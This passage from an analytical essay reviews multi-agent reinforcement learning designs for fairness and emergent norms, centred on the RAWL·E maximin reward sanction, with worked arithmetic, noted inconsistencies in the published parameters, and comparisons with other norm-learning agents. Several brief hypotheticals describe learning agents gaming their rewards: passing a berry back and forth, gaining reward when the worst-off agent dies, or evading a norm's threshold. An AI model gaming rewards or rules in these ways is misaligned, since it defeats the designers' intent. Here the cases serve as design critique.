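Of these measures, only the Gini index takes some arithmetic. Suppose four agents have eaten 2, 4, 6 and 8 berries. The differences within the six pairs are 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 2, totaling 20. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles the total to 40, and divides by twice the number of agents times the number of berries eaten, so the index is $40/(2 \times 4 \times 20) = 0.25$.

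If the agent with 8 berries had given two to the agent with 2, the values would be 4, 4, 6 and 6. The index would fall to 0.10 and the minimum would rise from 2 to 4, while the total would stay at 20. If instead the agent with 6 had given one berry to the agent with 4, the values would be 2, 5, 5 and 8. The index would still fall, to 0.225, but the worst-off agent would have gained nothing. A lower Gini index alone is therefore not evidence that a maximin agent is improving the outcome of the worst-off agent.

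Woodgate and colleagues describe the index as running from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect inequality. By the standard formula, however, the maximum for four agents is 0.75, reached when one of them eats all 20 berries. A value of 0.2 is therefore a little over a quarter of the possible maximum.

Episode length is a strange measure for a study of fairness because it doesn't reflect how early the worst-off agents die. An episode ends when the last agent dies, so a society in which three agents starve at step 5 and the fourth lives to step 50 gets the full score.

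Deaths also make the minimum ambiguous. Suppose one agent has died and the other three have well-being scores of 8, 10 and 12. The minimum is 0 if the dead agent counts and 8 if it does not. Woodgate and colleagues remove dead agents from the grid but do not say whether they also remove them from the measures. If they do remove them from the measures, the minimum can rise because the worst-off agent has died.

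Xu and colleagues criticise many fairness rewards for being based on a single moment rather than on what happens over time. Two agents that take turns at a rich patch may look unequal at every step but still end up with the same number of berries. It is therefore useful to measure both well-being, which describes one moment, and the number of berries eaten, which builds up over the episode.

Woodgate and Ajmeri record berry totals at the end of each episode. They also report the maximum, the number of berries that the best-off agent has. In the RAWL·E study, the figure captions suggest that the averages are taken over all the steps of an episode. The spread of the numbers fits this reading. When every step is included, a count that climbs steadily from zero has a standard deviation of about 0.58 times its mean, and the reported ratios for total berries eaten are between 0.60 and 0.63. If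 so, the final count for ordinary agents in the allotment harvest was probably about twice the reported average of about 19 berries.

### Printed parameters that do not fit the results

The settings that Woodgate and colleagues give for their two worlds cannot have produced the results they report. An agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 at each step, so it would live for 500 steps without eating any berries. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so even an agent that never ate would finish with at least 4.5 health, and no agent could have died.

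| Quantity | Implied by the printed settings | Reported averages |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 50 | 38.1 to 48.2 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | at least 450 | 5.8 to 10.8 |
| Total well-being of the four agents | at least 1,800 | 35 to 60 |

An episode can end before its 50-step limit only if the whole society dies. Ordinary agents in the capabilities harvest had the shortest average episode, at 38.1 steps. Even if every society that died had done so immediately, about 24% of these episodes would have had to end early to produce this average. The real share must be higher, since societies do not die at the first step.

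The conference version and the longer version with appendices give the same values, so this is not a slip in only one of them. The other settings that Woodgate and colleagues tried, listed in the appendix, do not resolve the discrepancy, because even the harshest combination, 5.0 health with a loss of 0.1 per step, keeps a starving agent alive for 50 steps. An unexplained rescaling could account for the low well-being figures, but it could not shorten the episodes.

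The most likely explanation is that the experiments used a much lower starting health or a much faster decay than the table gives. The rule that an agent needs 0.6 health to throw a berry also suggests this. Under the printed settings, no agent's health would fall close to 0.6, so the rule would have no effect. With a starting health of around 1, it would often matter. This is only a guess, and other combinations of settings could also fit.

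Woodgate and colleagues' paper does not make clear how much health the agents started with, how fast they lost it, or how many steps a berry added to their lives. Readers can look for these values in the settings of the code, which the team published on Zenodo, a public repository.

The mismatch does not by itself undermine the comparison between RAWL·E agents and ordinary ones, provided that both ran under the same settings, but it does affect what the comparison means. In a garden rebuilt from the printed table, no agent could starve within an episode, so throwing a berry to another agent could make the agents more equal but could not prevent a death.

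## How an agent turns the worst-off member's position into a reward

The ethics module, a part of a RAWL·E agent's program, adds a term to the agent's reward that depends on how the worst-off agent in the society is doing. A baseline agent, which is the same learner without a fairness principle, observes the same things, including every agent's well-being, but has little reason to use that information without this term.

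### From two minimums to one number

Woodgate and colleagues set out the learning loop as an algorithm. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state $s$ and chooses an action, usually the one with the highest estimated value.
2. It acts, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$.
3. The ethics module reads every agent's well-being in both states, $u_1, \dots, u_n$ before the act and $u'_1, \dots, u'_n$ after it, and finds the minimum of each list.
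4. It compares the two minimums and returns a self-directed sanction $F$.
5. The agent adds the sanction to the environment's reward, $r' = r + F$, and learns from $r'$.

The sanction can take only three values:

$$F = \begin{cases} +0.4 & \text{if } \min_i u'_i > \min_i u_i, \\ 0 & \text{if } \min_i u'_i = \min_i u_i, \\ -0.4 & \text{if } \min_i u'_i < \min_i u_i. \end{cases}$$

Woodgate and colleagues compare the positive sanction to the happiness people get from helping and the negative one to guilt.

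To learn from $r'$, the agent stores the two states, the action and the shaped reward in a memory. At every step it draws 64 stored experiences at random and moves its estimates towards $r' + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b)$. It takes the $Q$ in this target from a copy of the network that it refreshes only every 50 steps, so the target does not shift with each correction. The network receives only the sum $r'$, so a reward of 0.4 for raising the minimum while walking is indistinguishable from a reward of 0.4 for eating a berry while the minimum fell.

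The full list of rewards is as follows.

| Event | Baseline agent | RAWL·E agent |
|---|---|---|
| Survive to the end of the episode | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Forage where a berry is growing | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try to eat or throw without a berry | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Try to throw without enough health or a recipient | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |
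| The minimum rises | 0 | 0.4 |
| The minimum stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| The minimum falls | 0 | −0.4 |

Woodgate and colleagues lowered the rewards for eating and foraging so that RAWL·E agents would not do better simply because they had an extra source of reward. But the adjustment also changed the differences between the rewards for possible acts, and an agent's behaviour depends on those differences. Before the ethics module adds any sanction, the reward for eating exceeds the reward for throwing by 0.5 for a baseline agent and by only 0.3 for a RAWL·E agent. The penalty for a failed throw is also half as large for the RAWL·E agent. The study has only two societies, and a third with the lower rewards but no sanction would have separated the effect of maximin from the effect of the adjustment.

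### One step, worked through

Suppose the well-being of four agents is (30, 9, 7, 10) and agent 1 is carrying a berry. A berry adds 10 steps of life, and every agent loses 1 unit of well-being per step.

| Agent 1's act | Well-being afterwards | Minimum | RAWL·E reward | Baseline reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw to agent 3 | (19, 8, 16, 9) | rises from 7 to 8 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Eat | (29, 8, 6, 9) | falls from 7 to 6 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 1.0 |

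The baseline agent earns more by eating, and the RAWL·E agent earns more by throwing. Since eating adds nothing to well-being, the baseline agent prefers it only because the environment pays for it. (The example assumes that agent 1 is healthy enough to throw. Under the printed settings, the required 0.6 health is worth 60 steps by itself, so an agent at 30 could not throw at all.)

The reward depends on which agent catches the berry. If agent 1 throws to agent 2 or agent 4 instead, agent 3 still drops to 6 and the reward is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. If the environment picked the recipient at random, the average reward for a throw would be about 0.37, slightly less than for eating. So in a case like this, an agent learns useful throwing from the sanction only if some rule directs berries to the agents that need them.

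The result also depends on when the ethics module reads the second list. The values in the table are based on the module reading it after all four agents have acted and lost a step of life. The module could instead read it right after agent 1's turn, before the others have lost anything. The published algorithm allows either, though the order of operations that Woodgate and colleagues list for each agent fits the second option slightly better.

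If the module reads the list straight after the agent's own turn, throwing to agent 3 raises the minimum from 7 to 9 and still earns 0.9. Eating leaves the minimum at 7, so the sanction is 0 and the reward is 0.8. Throwing now earns only 0.1 more, and only because the reward for eating was lowered. At the baseline reward of 1.0, eating would be the better choice even with the sanction. The better choice therefore depends heavily on the size of the sanction, but the published list of settings the team tried does not include it.

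This timing also means that the negative sanction, or "guilt", goes mainly to the agent that needs help. A well-fed agent doesn't change the minimum well-being by eating, but when the worst-off agent finds no berry on its turn, its well-being falls, and the minimum falls with it.

### Ties and the size of a change

When two agents share the lowest position, helping one of them does not raise the minimum. Suppose the first list is (37, 7, 7, 17) and the module reads the second list after everyone has acted. If agent 1 throws a berry to agent 3, the second list is (26, 6, 16, 16). The minimum has fallen to 6 because agent 2 is a step closer to starving, so agent 1 earns 0.1, whereas eating would have earned it 0.4.

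An agent that learns to look ahead can partly overcome this. If agent 1 has two berries and throws the second to agent 2, all four agents reach 15, and the second throw earns 0.9. The two throws earn 1.0 in total (ignoring the discount for later rewards), compared with 0.8 for eating both berries. With only one berry, the agent earns more by eating it. If the module reads the list immediately after the agent's own turn, eating earns more even with two berries, 1.6 compared with 1.4.

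Ties are probably common in the berry worlds. All agents start with the same health and an empty bag, and all lose health at the same rate, so only gaining or giving away a berry can separate their well-being. At the end of any step, the well-being of two living agents must therefore be equal or differ by a whole number of berries, unless the code limits health in a way the paper does not mention. The example of 30, 9, 7 and 10 could not arise under these rules. All four agents are tied at the start, and the minimum cannot rise until the last of them has a berry. The garden with one poor plot is a favourable case, because once the three better-placed gardeners have each picked a berry, the fourth alone is worst off and a single berry thrown to it can raise the minimum.

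Leximin would prefer throwing to eating in the tied example, because the lowest position is the same after either action and the second-lowest is better after throwing. But the agent would have to compare the two results with each other. The existing test compares each result with the earlier state, and the lowest position falls in both cases, so replacing maximin with leximin in that test would not help.

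The sanction also does not depend on the size of the change. When the only agent at the minimum gets a berry, the minimum typically rises by 9, because the berry adds 10 steps and every agent loses one. When nobody helps, the minimum typically falls by 1. The rise adds 0.4 to the reward and the fall subtracts 0.4. Suppose the minimum rises from 7 to 16 and then falls by 1 at each of the next nine steps, back to 7. If the module reads the second list after everyone has acted, every agent alive throughout receives a total of $0.4 - 9 \times 0.4 = -3.2$, although the minimum ends where it began and was never below 7.

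### Credit for what others did, and for a death

If the module waits until everyone has acted, an agent can also receive credit for a change it didn't cause. Suppose agent 1 eats in the original example while agent 3 happens to find a berry. The minimum rises from 7 to 8, and agent 1 receives $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$ for eating. This mostly adds noise, since agent 3 would have found the berry whatever agent 1 did.

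The effect is worse when two agents could both help. Suppose agents 1 and 4 are both at 30 and each has a berry. If one throws its berry to agent 3 and the other eats, the thrower earns 0.9 and the eater 1.2. If both eat, each earns 0.4. Each agent earns more by helping than it would if nobody helped, but it earns the most when the other agent helps instead. The sanction was meant to make agents considerate, but here it also gives each a new reason to wait for the other.

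An agent could earn a higher reward for letting the worst-off member die than for saving it. PriENE, the agent that Woodgate and Ajmeri tested in the colours harvest, uses the same before-and-after comparison, and its formulas define the number of agents as the number still alive. Suppose four agents have well-being of (30, 9, 1, 10), and agent 1 eats its berry. Agent 3 dies, and the survivors have 29, 8 and 9. If agent 3 no longer counts, the minimum has risen from 1 to 8, and agent 1 would receive 1.2 under the RAWL·E rewards. It would have received only 0.9 for saving agent 3 with a throw.

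This fault is possible, but nobody has shown that it occurs in either system. It would occur only if the module drops the dead agent from the second list but not from the first, and reads the second list after agent 3 has died. If the module reads the list right after agent 1's turn, agent 3 is still alive, and the throw earns more. Anyone who reuses the published code for either agent should check how it counts the dead and when it reads the second list.

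Keeping dead agents on the list at zero removes the reward for letting one die. But after the first death, the minimum stays at zero for the rest of the episode, so the sanction is 0 whatever the survivors do and no longer guides them on the worst-off agent still alive.

### A fall in the minimum or a missed chance to raise it

The paper gives two versions of the rule for the negative sanction. In the equation and the algorithm, the agent receives −0.4 whenever the minimum falls, but in the section on rewards, it receives −0.4 only if an available action would have improved the minimum and it chose a different one.

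The two versions give the same rewards in the first worked example, but they differ for an agent that cannot help. Suppose agent 4 has an empty bag and is walking towards a berry several squares away while agent 3 gets hungrier. If the module waits for everyone to act, agent 4 receives −0.4 under the equation and 0 under the verbal description. The verbal description is closer to ordinary ideas of guilt, because people do not usually blame someone for failing to do the impossible. However, it is harder to program, since the agent would have to work out what each alternative action would have done. The algorithm takes only the two lists of well-being as input, so the experiments probably used the equation.

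A penalty that an agent receives whatever it does cannot affect its choice at that step, because it lowers every option equally. It can still lower the value of staying alive. The penalty for dying is 1.0, while three unavoidable penalties add up to 1.2. In principle, an agent unlikely to find food would then get a higher total reward by dying early. This does not seem to have happened often, because RAWL·E societies survived slightly longer on average than baseline societies in both worlds.

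### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add a bonus to the reward without changing which policy is best. The bonus has to be a difference in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back to a lower one.

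The guarantee follows from adding up the bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This amount depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return equally and the best policy stays the same. The bonus can only change how quickly the agent finds that policy. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy.

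A potential-based version of maximin could use $\Phi = 0.4 \min_i u_i$. With $\gamma = 1$, it gives the same bonuses as RAWL·E in the first worked example, +0.4 for the throw and −0.4 for eating, because the minimum changes by 1 each time. The two signals differ when the changes vary in size. Suppose the minimum rises from 7 to 16 in one step, then falls back to 7 in nine steps of 1. The potential-based version gives +3.6 for the rise and −0.4 for each fall, for a total of 0. RAWL·E gives +0.4 for the rise and −0.4 for each fall, for a total of −3.2. Because RAWL·E uses only the sign of each change, its total depends on how the minimum changed along the way, even when it ends where it started. RAWL·E therefore does not guarantee that an agent's best policy is the same as it would be without the sanction.

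With several learners, the cancellation still works for each agent as long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, so a potential-based bonus doesn't change any agent's best response to the others. It can still affect which of several stable patterns the group settles into, because it changes what the agents try first while learning.

### Whether the best policy should change

The designer adds maximin because the best policy under the environment's rewards may leave the fourth gardener to starve. A potential-based bonus would defeat this purpose, because it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Any fairness in the agent's behaviour would then come from incomplete training.

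In practice, the sanction gives the agent a further goal. The word "shaping" obscures this. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe reward shaping as immediate feedback based on heuristics, which suggests an aid for reaching a goal the agent already has. The sanction is closer to the approach in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), in which designers encode moral principles as intrinsic rewards, meaning rewards that the agent generates for itself.

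RAWL·E's weakness is that its new goal is not quite maximin, not that it lacks the guarantee. Ignoring discounting, the sanctions over an episode add up to 0.4 times the difference between the number of rises and the number of falls in the minimum (rises minus falls). Maximising this total gives an agent no direct incentive to achieve a high minimum. A simple alternative would be to reward the agent at every step with the minimum itself, multiplied by a small constant $k$. Its goal would then be the environment's rewards plus $k$ times the sum of the minimum over the episode, so a designer could at least state the trade-off the agent is making. Helping one of several members tied for worst-off would still earn no extra reward at first, and the designer would still have to decide how to count members who have died.

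This alternative still puts the agent's own meals and the worst-off member's position on a single scale. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) instead use a learning method with several objectives. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that separate reward functions for ethical values are easier to interpret morally, because each can stand for a different moral reason for an action. In RAWL·E, a designer who kept the sanction separate could see whether an agent threw a berry for the 0.5 reward or to help the worst-off member.

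Separating the rewards doesn't settle how much each should count. The same 2026 paper criticises the design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for ranking the values in a fixed order, which makes their relative importance the same in every situation. If maximin always came first in the garden, an agent would give up any number of its own meals for the smallest rise in the minimum. RAWL·E's fixed sanction of 0.4 prevents that, but the sanction is the same whether the minimum rises by one step or nine.

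## How repeated behaviour is recorded as a norm

The shaped reward determines what a RAWL·E agent learns, but the result is stored in many thousands of network weights that nobody can read as a rule. The agent's norms module keeps a separate, readable record. After every act, it stores a condition paired with an action, which Woodgate and colleagues call a behaviour. One behaviour their agents learned is "IF high health, medium berries, low neighbour well-being THEN throw". The condition is a coarse summary of part of what the agent observed, because with exact numbers almost no situation would occur twice and the module would have no repetitions to count.

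### How a behaviour gains and loses fitness

If the agent has already acted this way under the same condition, the module updates the behaviour's fitness. If not, it adds the behaviour to the agent's own list, the behaviour base. Every 10 steps, it checks whether the base has outgrown its maximum size and, if so, deletes the least fit behaviours. The formula for fitness is

$$\tau = \text{num} \cdot r' \cdot \lambda^{\eta}.$$

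Here num is the numerosity, the number of times the agent has used the behaviour. The other terms are the shaped reward $r'$, the behaviour's age $\eta$ and a decay rate $\lambda$. Woodgate and colleagues do not give a value for $\lambda$, so the examples here assume 0.95. Suppose an agent has used a throwing behaviour 12 times, the behaviour is 10 steps old, and the latest throw raised the minimum and earned 0.9. Its fitness is $12 \times 0.9 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 6.5$. If the latest throw had gone to the wrong neighbour and earned 0.1, the fitness would be about 0.7. (This assumes that $r'$ is the reward from the latest use, which the formula leaves open.)

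The formula gives odd results for some common behaviours. Walking across an empty square earns no reward, so its fitness is 0 however often the agent does it. If the minimum falls during the walk, the reward is −0.4, and every further use lowers the fitness. If age counts from first use, even a behaviour that the agent uses at every step for a constant reward reaches its highest fitness after about 20 steps and then declines, because the decay outpaces the growth in the count.

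The reported results do not fit the formula. A baseline agent earns 0.5 for a throw, so the fitness of its throwing norms should be at most about half their numerosity, or slightly more if a throw sometimes coincides with another reward. In the allotment harvest, average fitness was 46.5 and average numerosity was 26.3, a fitness of about 1.8 per use. The code may add each new value to the old one instead of replacing it. Until someone checks the code, the fitness figures are hard to interpret, and numerosity is the safer measure.

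### When a behaviour counts as shared

At every step, the module also compares the agents' behaviour bases and adds any behaviour found in at least 90% of them to a shared norm base. These experiments have four agents, so a behaviour becomes a norm only if all four have it. If the code counts only living agents, the threshold becomes trivial near the end of some episodes, because every behaviour in the last survivor's base meets it.

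The 90% refers to the share of agents that hold a behaviour, and an agent holds a behaviour after using it once. Four agents that have each thrown one berry while in good health therefore share a throwing norm until the module deletes it, even if they usually eat in that condition. Eating while in good health can be a norm at the same time. Numerosity partly makes up for counting single uses by showing how often the agents used each rule.

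After the test episodes, Woodgate and colleagues pooled the norms and merged specific ones into general rules, such as "IF no berries THEN move". One merged rule for RAWL·E agents is "IF high health THEN throw". They take its generality as a sign that cooperation covers more circumstances. But the merged rule omits the condition that the neighbour has low well-being, which connected throwing with maximin. Neither version specifies who should receive the berry. Two healthy agents could in principle pass one berry back and forth, each earning 0.5 per throw, and the module would record a strong throwing norm that helped nobody. No one has reported this happening, but it could not be ruled out from the recorded norms alone.

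### A record that does not guide action

In the published algorithm, an act reaches the norms module only after the agent has performed it and updated its Q-network. The norm base does not affect which action the agent chooses. The agent also receives no penalty for departing from a recorded norm, because the self-directed sanction depends only on the minimum. Removing the norms module would therefore not change the agents' behaviour.

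The sanction changes what the networks learn, and the networks' behaviour then produces both the outcomes and the entries in the norm base. The recorded norms describe this behaviour but do not cause it. This affects how to read the study's hypotheses, which state that norms emerging in the RAWL·E society "lead to" better outcomes such as a higher minimum experience.

### Whether a shared regularity is a norm

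In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms more strictly. A group has a social norm when enough of its members know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions: they expect others to follow it, and they believe that others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Opening umbrellas in the rain is only a shared habit, because people would do it whatever others did.

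An agent alone on the grid would also learn "IF no berries THEN move", because the environment penalises trying to eat or throw without a berry. Agents can therefore share this rule without it being a social norm. A simple control would be to train four agents in separate worlds and discard every rule they still had in common. Rules about throwing would remain, because an agent on its own has no one to throw berries to.

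The repeated behaviour would still not be a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because an agent in the berry worlds observes its neighbours' well-being but not what they have done or what they expect. If someone stopped the training and replaced three of the four agents with ones that never throw berries, the fourth would keep throwing them under the same conditions for as long as its own health allowed. Someone following a norm in this sense would eventually stop after seeing that nobody else followed it.

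There is still a good case for the simpler definition. An observer can apply it by counting how often a behaviour occurs, whereas there is no obvious place to look for an expectation in a Q-network. Other studies use the same 90% threshold, which makes them easier to compare. The definition also suits a study of fairness, because the worst-off agent's health depends on what the others do rather than what they believe. It is less useful for predicting what happens when the group changes, because regularity alone gives newcomers nothing to learn from and gives nobody a reason to object when the behaviour stops.

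In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026), agents meet in pairs, and each follows its norm only if that is rational given the other's norm. Otherwise they play the best available Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Conformity therefore depends on whom an agent meets, which is part of what Bicchieri requires, but the agents have no beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

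### Explicit rules that choose the action

In an older design, the agent's rules determine its actions. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh, 2022) simulates agents that decide whether to let a phone ring. Each agent keeps up to 30 if-then rules, such as "ring if the caller is family". When a call comes in, the agent finds the rules whose conditions hold and picks the action for which they predict the highest reward, giving more weight to fitter rules.

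Suppose a family member makes an urgent call during a meeting. The rule for urgent calls predicts a reward of 1.5 for ringing and has a fitness of 0.6, the family rule predicts 0.8 for ringing with a fitness of 0.3, and the meeting rule predicts 1.0 for ignoring the call. The average prediction for ringing, weighted by fitness, is $(0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8)/0.9 \approx 1.27$. This is more than the 1.0 for ignoring the call, so the agent rings. It then moves the predictions of the two rules that supported ringing a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. A genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining the conditions of fit rules and adding or removing conditions at random.

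Woodgate and colleagues define fitness and numerosity differently from Agrawal and colleagues. For Agrawal and colleagues, fitness measures how accurately a rule predicts its reward, and numerosity counts copies of the rule. A rule that reliably predicts a terrible outcome can therefore have very high fitness. A designer who wanted fairer norms would need to change the reward, not the fitness.

The reward is a weighted sum of the payoffs to the people affected, and the weights influenced which norms emerged. When everyone's payoff had equal weight, agents that explained their decisions to one another converged on a single general norm, always ring, with 91.2% adoption. Selfish agents learned to ring for urgent calls and to ignore casual calls from strangers.

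Agrawal and colleagues' published payoffs show where maximin would change the result. Suppose a stranger makes a casual call during a meeting, and two neighbours accept the agent's reasons for ringing.

| Payoff | Ring | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Person called | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Caller | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each of two neighbours | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Minimum | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Ringing gives the higher sum of payoffs, but ignoring the call gives the higher minimum. If the agent learned from the minimum instead of the sum, its rules would come to predict the payoff of whoever did worst, and it would choose actions on that basis. Taking the minimum for each call is still crude, because the person disturbed today may be the caller tomorrow. It would be fairer to keep a running total for each person and reward the agent for raising the lowest total. Agrawal and colleagues name fairness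 as a direction for further research.

A recent design also evolves explicit rules, but for agents built on language models. Kumar, Saito and Niranjani (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a language model to rewrite and recombine sets of written rules, keeping those that did best on a measure of social welfare. The best set scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with knowledge of the objective and 0.249 for a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A fairness criterion could be included in the score that decides which rules are kept. The choice of score matters because the search found rules that people and a strong model had not written, and it would probably also find rules that sacrifice one agent whenever the score permits it.

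An agent may exploit rules that guide its actions, a problem that does not arise when the rules are only a passive record. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a learner supervised by advisers that argue about which norms apply in each situation. Such a learner may game the norms instead of acting as the designer intended, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For instance, if a garden enforced "IF high health THEN throw", an agent could keep its health just below the "high" mark and never have to throw anyone a berry.

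### Rules inferred from what others do

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that infer norms by watching others. The agents assume that everyone else follows a common set of rules while pursuing their own interests, so if someone passes up an apple for no selfish reason, that is evidence of a rule against taking it. Suppose an agent gives such a rule a 10% chance, and that others would pass up the apple 90% of the time if the rule existed and 30% of the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple each time the agent sees someone pass up the apple. Its confidence rises from 10% to 25%, then to 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%, so five observations take it past the 95% threshold that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use for a learned norm.

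The agent then plans around the rules it believes in. If it treats its beliefs about them as independent, its reward is

$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h),$$

where $P_i(\nu)$ is its confidence in rule $\nu$, $C_i(\nu)$ is its internal cost for breaking the rule, and $\nu(h)$ is 1 if its conduct breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. This comes closer to Bicchieri's account than a RAWL·E agent does, because the agent's compliance depends on what it thinks others do. It still has no beliefs about what others expect of it.

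In one experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that practised five of 68 candidate rules. Within 300 steps it had learned 83% of the practised rules on average, whereas methods that learn from sanctions without a model of the world need millions of steps. But the others practised only 32% of the rules it accepted. For example, the river never became more than 55% polluted because the others cleaned it, and newcomers concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

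The errors were biased in a way that matters for fairness. One of the five rules obliged farmers to pay the agents that cleaned the river, and the newcomer's confidence in it averaged only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the rule appeared not to exist. In another experiment, older agents died and newcomers replaced them. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Feeding a starving neighbour would be an obligation, and this method seems worst at preserving norms of that kind.

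*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) applies similar inference to medical norms. It adds adaptive learning rates and momentum to how beliefs are updated, partly because such learners may acquire useless or irrational norms. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark for normative competence in social interaction, notes that many existing tests use recognisable conventions. An agent could pass such tests by already knowing the convention, without inferring anything from the behaviour around it.

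Maximin could enter the design by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan through the agent's prior beliefs about rules or through its cost for breaking them, $C_i(\nu)$. The cost is the better place, because the agent could then recognise an unfair rule and have little incentive to obey it. A higher prior on fair rules would bias the agent towards believing that its society was fair, whatever the society did. A designer could make $C_i(\nu)$ larger for rules that raise the worst-off agent's well-being, which the agent could estimate with the model of the world it already uses for planning. Rules that leave the minimum well-being unchanged would still need some cost, or the agents would lose useful conventions such as which side of a path to walk on.

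## How norms are enforced, by the agent itself and by others

A RAWL·E agent sanctions itself through built-in guilt or satisfaction. No other agent has to use a turn or a berry to punish it, and the sanction works even if nobody else sees the act. But it affects only agents designed to have it. An ordinary agent that joins the garden receives no penalty when a neighbour starves, and the berry worlds have no action that lets the others punish it.

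*Noe* (2021) offers some evidence that self-directed sanctions speed up learning. Its simulated agents wait in queues, and in one society each agent gives itself +1 for keeping a norm and −1 for breaking it. That society learned the norm faster than one in which agents only sanctioned each other. In the slower society, some agents took advantage of those that had learned early to comply, and many agents died before behaviour settled. The emotional self-sanctions may not fully explain the difference, because agents in the faster society also weighed the likely consequences of their actions.

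The main experiments on enforcement between learning agents date from 2018 to 2024. They differ in what an agent must be able to observe and why it would punish others.

### Envy and guilt

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They took the formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt:

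$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ has earned and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha_i$ term is envy, which grows as others get further ahead of the agent, and the $\beta_i$ term is guilt, which grows as the agent gets further ahead of others. Agents get apples at different times, so the learning agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less and less, and each agent can see everyone's total. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

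Envy can motivate an agent to punish others. In Harvest, the orchard game in which overpicked patches die, each agent can fire a fining beam that takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's. Suppose one agent has held back and earned 10, while the other four have earned 20 each. With envy alone, its utility is $10 - \frac{5}{4} \times 40 = -40$. If it fines one of the four, its reward drops to 9 and the target's to −30, so only three agents are still ahead of it, by 11 each. Its utility is now $9 - \frac{5}{4} \times 33 = -32.25$. The fine raises the envious agent's utility by 7.75, whereas it would lower a selfish agent's by 1.

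In Harvest, the orchard game, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard productive, because its fines deterred overharvesting. The fines also used up a huge share of the group's gains. Envy did not help in Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, because fines don't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt did help there, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly. But selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so most of the group has to have the trait. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, its benefit disappeared.

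Neither feeling is the same as maximin. The fine in the example lowers the lowest earnings from 10 to −30, so an agent that judged single acts by maximin would never fire, even if the fines later saved the orchard for everyone. In a small test game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing. Maximin gives no reason to do that, because the poorer player's position stays the same.

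Guilt is closer to what a designer of fair agents wants. In another test game, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. The guilt term also never penalises the agent with the least, whereas the maximin sanction can fall on the agent that needs help. Its weakness is that an agent can reduce its guilt by helping any agent that is behind it, not just the worst-off.

### Learning what the group punishes

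Envy and guilt require agents to see one another's rewards, which may be private. Vinitsky and colleagues designed agents that need to see only who punishes whom. An agent can fire a punishing beam at any other agent within range, or hold back, and all the agents learn which it did. Firing counts as disapproval and holding back as approval. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what the agent sees.

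The agent then gets a bonus for joining in punishment when its classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more. If it punishes when the chance is lower, it gets a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. It gets neither if it doesn't punish. Among ordinary selfish agents, punishment burdens the punisher while everyone shares the benefit, and these rewards solve that problem. People also learn rules about when to punish, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls metanorms, and these vary a great deal between societies.

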